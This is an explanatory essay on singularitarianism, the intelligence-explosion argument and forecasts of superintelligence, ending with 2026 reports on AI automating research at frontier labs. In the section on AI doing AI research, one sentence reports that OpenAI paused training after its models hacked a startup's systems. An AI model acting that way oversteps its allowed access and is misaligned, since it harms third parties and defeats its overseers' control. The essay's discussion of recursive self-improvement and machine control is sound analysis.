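# Singularitarianism and the Expectation of Superintelligent AI

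## What singularitarians believe, and the terms they use

Singularitarianism is the belief that people can build machines more intelligent than humans, will probably do so soon, and should guide this development so that it benefits everyone. The movement took shape around 2000 among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Its name comes from the singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than humans begin to set the pace of technological change.

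Few people now call themselves singularitarians, but many scientists, executives and politicians think that superintelligence is coming soon, whether or not they want it to, and that someone must align it with human interests before it arrives. This wider view, which shares most of singularitarianism's claims but not its enthusiasm, can fairly be called "the expectation of superintelligence".

### The basic terms

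Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do, though definitions differ. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the British futurist David Wood emphasizes common sense. He says an AGI would have as much common sense and general knowledge as any human, so it would handle unexpected events at least as well. He contrasts AGI with systems that plan routes, screen molecules or win at games. General-purpose language models have since blurred that contrast, and people who agree on what such a model can do still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

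A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive field. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) distinguished two types: a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is human-like but runs very fast, and a "strongly" superhuman mind, which differs in kind from a human one. To illustrate the difference, he doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would produce any human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak type.

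Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the process into feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because each cycle requires only training a new model, while each cycle of the chip production loop requires building new factories. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each gain comes faster than the last. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without an explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress may slow down even when AI does all the research.

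Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. These two goals can conflict, since a system that faithfully serves a malicious user meets the first but not the second. A misaligned system need not be hostile. Wood compares it to builders who have nothing against ants but destroy an ant colony to put up a shopping mall.

### Three things called "the singularity"

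The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a function has no value. *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, a blog post that objects to the borrowing, gives the example of 1/x, which has no value at x = 0 and grows without limit as x approaches 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains, gravity in the equations tends to infinity and the results stop making physical sense. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him saying that technology was approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge quotes the remark and adds that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's earliest citation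 for the modern sense is an article by Vinge in the magazine *Omni* in 1983.

By the 2000s people were using one word for three ideas. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and is the central figure in the history of the movement.)

*Accelerating change* is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea that technological advances speed up further advances, so people who expect the future to change about as fast as the recent past expect too little. *Reinventing Humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) gives the example that three steps of 10 add up to 30 in linear growth but multiply to 1,000 in exponential growth. The strong form of the claim is that the curve is smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical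 account, notes that Kurzweil applies his "law of accelerating returns" to the rate of progress itself and infers that the singularity is inevitable as well as likely. However, an exponential curve has no singularity, because it is finite at every date and no point on it is special. Kurzweil therefore has to identify the event by its effects, and the 2006 article describes its essence as a world in which people can live as long as they choose.

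The *event horizon* is Vinge's idea that forecasts become unreliable once something more intelligent than humans exists, because every forecast assumes that humans are the most intelligent beings on the planet. In the strong version, the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue would have to play as well as Deep Blue. This argument does not rule out predicting outcomes, since a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict with great confidence that it will win. Claims that superintelligence will cure ageing or kill everyone are predictions about outcomes, and the strong version would rule out both. Vinge did not hold to the strong version himself, and a good part of his essay describes life after the horizon.

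The idea of an *intelligence explosion* goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. In Yudkowsky's strong version, which borrows from nuclear physics, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the chain grows until it reaches a physical limit. If each improvement set off only 0.9 others, the chain would die out after an average of ten improvements.

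The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might predict what computers will do in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the event-horizon school holds that no such prediction is possible, while the explosion school holds that progress will have outpaced the curve long before 2099, because researchers running on transistors would work faster than human ones.

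In a March 2000 letter to a programmers' magazine, which he reposted to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) blamed graphs for the confusion between these ideas. If computing speed doubles every two years and the researchers are themselves programs, they think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. The series adds up to four years, when speed would become infinite. Yudkowsky and others had "half-seriously" speculated along these lines. That curve does have a singularity in the mathematical sense, and it made other curves that run to infinity look relevant, such as a fit to world population that reaches infinity in 2029 and has nothing to do with intelligence.

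The confusion had practical effects. The Singularity Institute and Kurzweil launched an annual Singularity Summit together in 2006. But according to *The Singularity Wars*, it became clear over the years that the institute and Singularity University, the school associated with Kurzweil, shared almost nothing except the word "Singularity".

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge gave his essay at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, and later singularitarians treated it as a founding text. AI is only one of its subjects. Vinge saw four ways to superhuman intelligence:

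- computers that "wake up" and are more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better hardware. Because hardware had been improving steadily, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

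He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, decision software that takes guidance as well as giving it, and experiments with links to the brains of animal embryos. He had hoped this approach would also be safer but ended up unsure, because humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition and a mind built from scratch might be kinder. One of his reviewers also feared a "sinister elite" of amplified individuals.

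Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work, and no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge. But if the singularity could happen, he thought, it would, because each step in automation brings such a great advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else takes the step first. Vinge predicted the singularity but hardly championed it. He counted human extinction among the possible results and admitted that he would feel more comfortable watching from a thousand years away.

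### From believer to activist, and back

Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991, before Vinge's essay, to mean someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. Plus belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist group whose members liked to invent words and rename themselves. The Observer (1995) listed him among its notable members, along with a founder, Max More, who had changed his name from Max O'Connor. The word did not catch on quickly. More (2001) still left it out of his updated glossary for the group, though he mentioned it as an obvious candidate.

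Yudkowsky wanted the word "Singularitarian" for a movement. By his own account, quoted on the Alignment Forum wiki, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. He then redefined it in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a manifesto dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001. The manifesto cites an earlier definition, under which a Singularitarian was a person who advocates the idea that progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the event rather than the idea, and "-arian" to mean an active advocate rather than a believer. A Singularitarian became "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Enough other people adopted the name that Worley answered common questions about them in *Singularitarian FAQ*.

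Kurzweil loosened the meaning again in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which has a chapter entitled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". He used the word for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, whether or not they act on it. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, some writers then applied the word to anyone who predicts a singularity, and Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". By 2014 the label had lost its appeal, and Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) remarked that few people were willing to call themselves singularitarians.

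The term "singularitarianism" is now used mostly by critics and by people responding to them. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres included it in TESCREAL, their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply to them, defines singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. A person can hold that belief without wanting it to happen, which is roughly what the word meant when Plus used it thirty years ago.

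### The Singularitarian Principles

The manifesto is the closest thing the movement has to a creed, though Yudkowsky insisted that its principles were not articles of faith. Four of the principles define a Singularitarian.

*Singularity* is the loosest of these terms. A Singularitarian may expect a burst of economic growth that ends poverty, or the conversion of the planet into computers, or may hold that no one can say anything about what comes after the Singularity. Yudkowsky thought that these differences ought to have little effect on what a person does now, but that in practice how believers picture the Singularity shapes them.

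He described degrees of *activism* and gave them half-serious scores: 25 per cent for helping when an opportunity arises, 50 per cent for looking for opportunities, and 80 per cent for full-scale planning.

*Ultratechnology* says that the singularity is a natural event that people cause by technical means. Religious believers may join if they keep their beliefs out of the engineering, and so may people who think that the singularity is humanity's destiny for moral reasons. Yudkowsky asked both groups to keep such views quiet and out of the shared vocabulary, in which the singularity would happen, if at all, because someone pressed a button.

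*Globalism* requires Singularitarians to share the fate of everyone else. Someone who works towards a singularity hoping to be the first to upload her mind to a computer and leave humanity behind is not a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. A Singularitarian must therefore be able to count another Singularitarian's success as her own.

Globalism requires that the outcome be equal for everyone, but not that it be good. The text explicitly states that a Singularitarian may believe that the singularity will exterminate humanity, as long as she expects to die too. Yudkowsky wrote that even such a "Shiva-Singularity" might be a goal worth sharing, since dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. The usual summary is that singularitarians want superintelligence to benefit everyone. They do hope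 for this, but it was never part of the definition.

Yudkowsky offered five descriptive principles as majority opinions that a Singularitarian could reject. *Apotheosis* is the hope of endless growth for every human being. *Solidarity* includes the argument that humanity's best chance is to reach superintelligence as fast as possible, because someone will eventually build either that or a superweapon, and intelligence can at least have a conscience. *Intelligence* means deferring to minds better than ours, because nearly every past thinker got the deep questions wrong and we probably have too. *Independence* means that no one has authority over other Singularitarians, and that one would carry on alone if all the others died.

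*Nonsuppression* forbids attempts to stop a technology by force. Yudkowsky applied it even to nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. He believed nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a short worldwide war, but he opposed banning or regulating it. He argued that a ban in the democracies would hand the work to rogue states and terrorists, that futurists who each tried to suppress the technology they feared would cancel out one another's efforts, and that regulation of nanotechnology would spread to AI. He also did not trust himself, or any other human, to know which technologies the future could do without. Most of these arguments apply unchanged to AI, and people who oppose restrictions on AI research still make them.

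### Six claims

Singularitarianism, then, is a bundle, and a person can accept part of it. Six claims cover most of the ground:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It is near, a matter of years or a few decades.
3. It would come in a rapid, self-reinforcing burst.
4. It is desirable.
5. It must be aligned before anyone builds it.
6. It deserves priority over other concerns.

The first three claims are forecasts, and the rest are judgements about what to want and what to do. The claims are more independent than they seem. For example, superintelligence could be near but arrive gradually, or it could be a century away and then arrive within a week. The sixth claim does not follow from the other five, because priority also depends on what else needs attention and on whether work done now would help.

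People can hold some of these claims without the others. In 2000, Yudkowsky held all but the fifth. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, and even in the 2001 revision he called this "probably true". He has since reversed himself. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international halt. He still expects an abrupt leap in capability, though he now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce it before recursive self-improvement gets going. By his own definition he is no longer a Singularitarian, since he works to make the event less likely, and he has also given up Nonsuppression.

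Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, fits the old definition better than its author does, because he wants superintelligence and works to create it. His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* predicts a fairly smooth ascent and puts solving alignment ahead of making the technology cheap and widely available. The definition's requirement of globalism is harder for the head of a competing company to meet, but OpenAI's 2018 charter did contain a promise that would meet it. OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies present AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and thought then that machines might surpass people within five to twenty years. He and Altman both signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a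 priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Kurzweil is the convinced optimist of the group, and expects progress to follow a smooth curve rather than the explosion that the early Yudkowsky expected.

A senator who wants to ban superintelligence must think it is possible, and probably fairly near, or the bill would be pointless, but she need not believe in a burst. She doesn't think superintelligence is desirable, at least for now, and she rejects Vinge's view that such laws merely let someone else get there first. She is a singularitarian under the thin definition in Asterisk, but an opponent under Yudkowsky's.

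Wood still calls himself a singularitarian, and prints the word on his business card, but his desire for AGI depends on how it is designed. He thinks AGI is possible and could come within a few decades, though he says no one can rule a date in or out. He says a century's worth of progress might fit into ten years. Because the design could make the outcome dreadful or wonderful, he thinks the time to prevent harm is before the machine exists. He argues that anyone who worries about the misuse of today's narrow AI should worry even more about AGI.

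| | Possible | Near | Rapid burst | Desirable | Align first | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Likely | Not with present methods | Yes | Yes |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes | No, a smooth curve | Yes | Not a precondition | Not required |
| Altman | Yes | Yes | Fairly gradual | Yes | Yes | Among other risks |
| Hinton | Yes | Probably | Open | Doubtful | Yes | Among other risks |
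| A senator who seeks a ban | Yes | Probably | Open | No | Ban comes first | Enough for a law |
| Wood | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | If well designed | Yes | Yes |

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Hinton and tens of thousands of others signed. Signing implies that they think superintelligence is possible and dangerous, but not that they fully share the singularitarian expectation, since someone who expects superintelligence in 2080 could also sign sincerely.

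## The argument for an intelligence explosion

The belief that superintelligence would arrive rapidly rests on an argument that I. J. Good made in three sentences in 1965. Good had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, Good argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

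Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Gizmodo points out that people who retell the argument often drop this condition, along with the opening claim of Good's paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The condition is strange because it leaves the problem of control for the machine to solve, and the machine has to be obedient before anyone knows how to keep it so. In a 1959 lecture that Stafforini quotes, Good had said more bluntly that machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

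Good's definition implies that the machine can design better than any person, but not that it can design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills this gap by adding the premise that people built the first such machine. If it is better at design than its makers, it can design something better than anything they can make, including the machine itself.

That repair still compares the machine with "any man", but nobody designs a computer chip or a large AI model alone. A machine that beat every individual engineer might still do worse than ten thousand engineers working together. The argument also doesn't establish how fast intelligence would grow. If each generation of machines took thirty years to design the next, intelligence would grow without limit, but too slowly to be called an explosion.

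### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that opponents would have to pick the one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

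1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument is much less ambitious about dates than most singularitarians are. Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the term narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevented a singularity. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, for example, that does not count as a defeater, and the third premise is false.

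To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would behave like a person. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers, including John Searle, reply that a simulated brain might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

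The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He notes that biological reproduction is not extendible, since getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's most capable models come from machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

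The third premise contains Good's argument. Suppose each system can create a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed ratio. If the ratio is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. This requires what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10 per cent gain led to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain would level off at about 21 per cent. Chalmers says the thesis is the most crucial assumption, and that opponents would do best to attack it.

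He defends the thesis only briefly, arguing that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person of his day would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained and nobody denies that returns can be high (Thorstad, 2024). He also objects that it treats design ability as if it were intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work. Both objections are right, so the thesis needs better support than this example.

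Chalmers has a fallback argument that holds up better. It requires only an ability that helps in building better systems with that same ability, such as programming, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. An explosion in programming might improve scientific ability much more than wisdom or political skill. This version fits present AI, whose abilities are uneven.

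Chalmers thought motivation was the obstacle most likely to prevent an explosion. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might see that creating a more intelligent successor was not in its own interest.

### When growth speeds up

Chalmers's thesis is about generations of machines, but the dispute today is mostly about rates. Economists who study research have a standard equation for the problem. Let A be the capability of AI and L the effort that goes into research. Then, leaving out a constant:

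growth rate of A = L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the pace by only about 1.4, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the pace of a fixed-size team halves each time A doubles.

As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, L grows along with A. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate A^(λ−β). This rate rises as AI improves if λ is larger than β, stays constant if the two are equal, which means exponential growth, and falls if β is larger.

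A small difference in λ − β can determine whether successive doublings of A speed up or slow down. Each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before when λ − β is 0.2, and about 15 per cent more when it is −0.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
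| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20 years |

With a difference of 0.2, A would reach infinity after 7.7 years, which is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then. With a difference of −0.2, there is no explosion, but growth never stops, and AI still becomes a thousand times more capable within twenty years. Showing that returns diminish therefore does not show that superintelligence is impossible or even far off.

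A β above zero does not rule out an explosion, though sceptics often write as if it did. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chip density kept doubling every two years only because the industry put in eighteen times as much research effort. That is about 4.2 doublings of effort, while density doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, so λ in the equation is about five times as large as β. If chips had been doing the research, and the amount they did had grown in proportion to their density, progress would have sped up enormously.

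The weak point is the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to A. Doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the research it does. If doubling A multiplies research effort by only 2^s, where s is below 1, growth speeds up only if s times λ exceeds β. With the semiconductor figures, s would have to be greater than about 0.2. Economists and forecasters have tried to estimate λ and β for AI software, and some of their estimates imply that growth would speed up while others imply that it wouldn't.

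### Computing power and experiments

So far L has meant thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Suppose that thinking and computing power matter equally, so that L is the square root of their product, and that the supply of chips is fixed. The exponent on thinking then falls from λ to λ/2. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, growth speeds up when research needs only thinking, because λ − β is 0.2, but slows down when research also needs chips, because λ/2 − β is −0.2.

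Even this formula lets enough clever thinking make up for any shortage of chips. A stricter view is that some steps can't go faster at all. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth stays as it was, so the whole process runs only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran into this limit when Claude produced code so fast that human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

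People who expect an explosion reply that a better researcher needs fewer experiments, because it can test ideas on small models, stop failing runs early, and drop ideas that a weaker researcher would have tried. AI could also take over the code review, though another step would then become the bottleneck. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on how much room for savings there is, which nobody outside the companies knows.

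The supply of chips can also grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. More chips raise the pace in the equation, as more thinking does. But investors and customers pay for the chips, and this growth ends when they stop paying. It becomes part of the feedback loop only if better AI either earns the money for the next chips or designs and builds them.

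### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion for several weeks on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky held that one AI project might go from unimpressive to unstoppable in weeks or less, a scenario the two called "foom". His main reason was recursive self-improvement, but he also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans went to the moon. The last steps apparently weren't much harder to evolve than earlier ones, but they had an outsized effect.

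Hanson accepted that growth could become much faster, but he didn't believe that a single project would leave the rest of the world behind. He had estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, about every thousand years under farming, and about every fifteen years under industry. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to weeks or months. No single farm or factory took over the world after the earlier jumps, and Hanson argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements from many places and that firms gain more by trading with others than by making everything themselves.

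Hanson tested the idea on Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which invented the computer mouse and set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make its staff better at building tools. He asked why it had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that a mouse and a word processor leave the engineer's brain unchanged, so the loop always depended on a part that never improved. This answer uses Amdahl's law to explain why earlier loops died out, and it implies that an explosion could start only once AI did almost all of the research.

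Neither man's predictions held up especially well. Hanson thought that intelligence depended mainly on a huge stock of knowledge, and he admired Cyc, a project in which people typed common-sense facts into a database by hand. Language models contain a huge stock of knowledge, but it comes from applying a fairly simple learning algorithm to text, and Cyc contributed little. Yudkowsky imagined that a small team with the right insight might be enough. The companies now automating AI research spend tens of billions of dollars a year on it, and several of them are at a similar level, which is nearer to what Hanson expected. Hanson's point about who would win is separate from the question of λ and β, because growth could speed up across a whole industry without any one company pulling far ahead.

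### Physical limits and extraordinary claims

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, objected to the singularity on physical grounds, arguing that growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-shaped curve, which flattens when some resource runs short. Chalmers grants that most feedback loops in nature end this way. But he thinks the limit is probably far above human intelligence, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had recently reached the highest intelligence that physics allows. Growth that leveled off at a thousand times human ability would still be an intelligence explosion.

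Thorstad's case is broader. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and attacks only the growth that is supposed to follow. He points out that if intelligence rose by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, whereas in a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* it takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says that claims like this need extraordinary evidence, but that their defenders have offered only a few suggestive considerations.

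Much of his evidence is about ideas getting harder to find. In the 1950s, an inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, and argues that a better angler doesn't change what is left in the pond. He is right, but the number of researchers also matters, and the equation allows for both. AI would multiply the number of researchers. Hanson's doubling times also weaken the charge that acceleration is extraordinary, since growth has sped up at least twice before, though only after very long waits.

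His more fundamental objection concerns computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. On this view, s is close to zero.

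But whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had already conceded that a change of scale can make his argument succeed or fail. The argument depends on how much research a better system gets done, which chess ratings don't measure.

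### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, so some of this can now be measured. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which grades research tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work had reached AL5.

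Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to estimate that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development work. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude looked into how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade. The index measures a share of tasks, not the speed of research. If all tasks took equally long and the 26 per cent became instantaneous, research would go only about 35 per cent faster.

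OpenAI is also trying to automate research and gave an update in a blog post the same month. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company said in the post it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. In Chalmers's terms, such a pause is a defeater, though only a temporary one.

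The most informative figures come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic let its researchers examine internal data and interview staff between August and October, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with great uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it.

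This went beyond both what Anthropic had said and what outsiders had expected. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had reported no sustained doubling of its pace, and its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In the spring, Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Part of the difference is that METR saw results from unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone allow a less dramatic reading.

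The factor of two warrants caution. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period. METR takes no payment for its work, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

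Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, some said that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster. METR had already warned, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research gave a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times for an earlier model, compared with the staff's figure of four. Even if staff did work four times faster, progress would be only about 1.7 times faster under the illustrative numbers used above, where λ is 0.8 and computing power counts for half.

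A doubled pace is consistent with the early part of an explosion, but also with a negative λ − β. When AI first joins the research, L jumps and progress speeds up. Whether it keeps speeding up depends on what happens once AI supplies most of the effort, but Anthropic's researchers still use their models mainly as assistants. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

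The most helpful evidence would be about bottlenecks, but the public can't see it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz says the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

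## Predictions of when superintelligence will arrive

People have been predicting thinking machines within a generation for about as long as computers have existed. Two predictions from 1965 proved wrong. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

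In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of amateurs and to those that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on intuition alone, but it doesn't show that human-level AI is far off, since a correct prediction could also follow a run of premature ones.

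### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his prediction on the growth of computing power. He plotted how many calculations per second a thousand dollars buys, starting with the tabulating machines of about 1900. The number rises across five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical devices to integrated circuits. Each kind follows an S-curve and runs into limits, which lead engineers to develop a successor, so computing power per dollar keeps rising exponentially. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns.

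In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, a thousand dollars would buy that much computing around 2020. He allowed most of another decade for the software, which he expected to come largely from scanning and reverse-engineering the brain, and so set 2029 as the date for a machine that can pass for human in conversation.

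Kurzweil used the same curve to set the date of the singularity at 2045. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy 10^26 calculations per second, which is the figure for one human brain multiplied by ten billion people. Spending a trillion dollars a year would then add a billion times the power of all human brains every year, which Kurzweil decided was enough to call a "singularity".

Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity depends on his choice of a billion times human capacity as the threshold. His figures for 2020 and 2045 imply that computing power per dollar doubles about every nine months, so a threshold of a thousand times human capacity would have given 2030. He also derives the date from computing power alone, assuming that intelligence comes with it.

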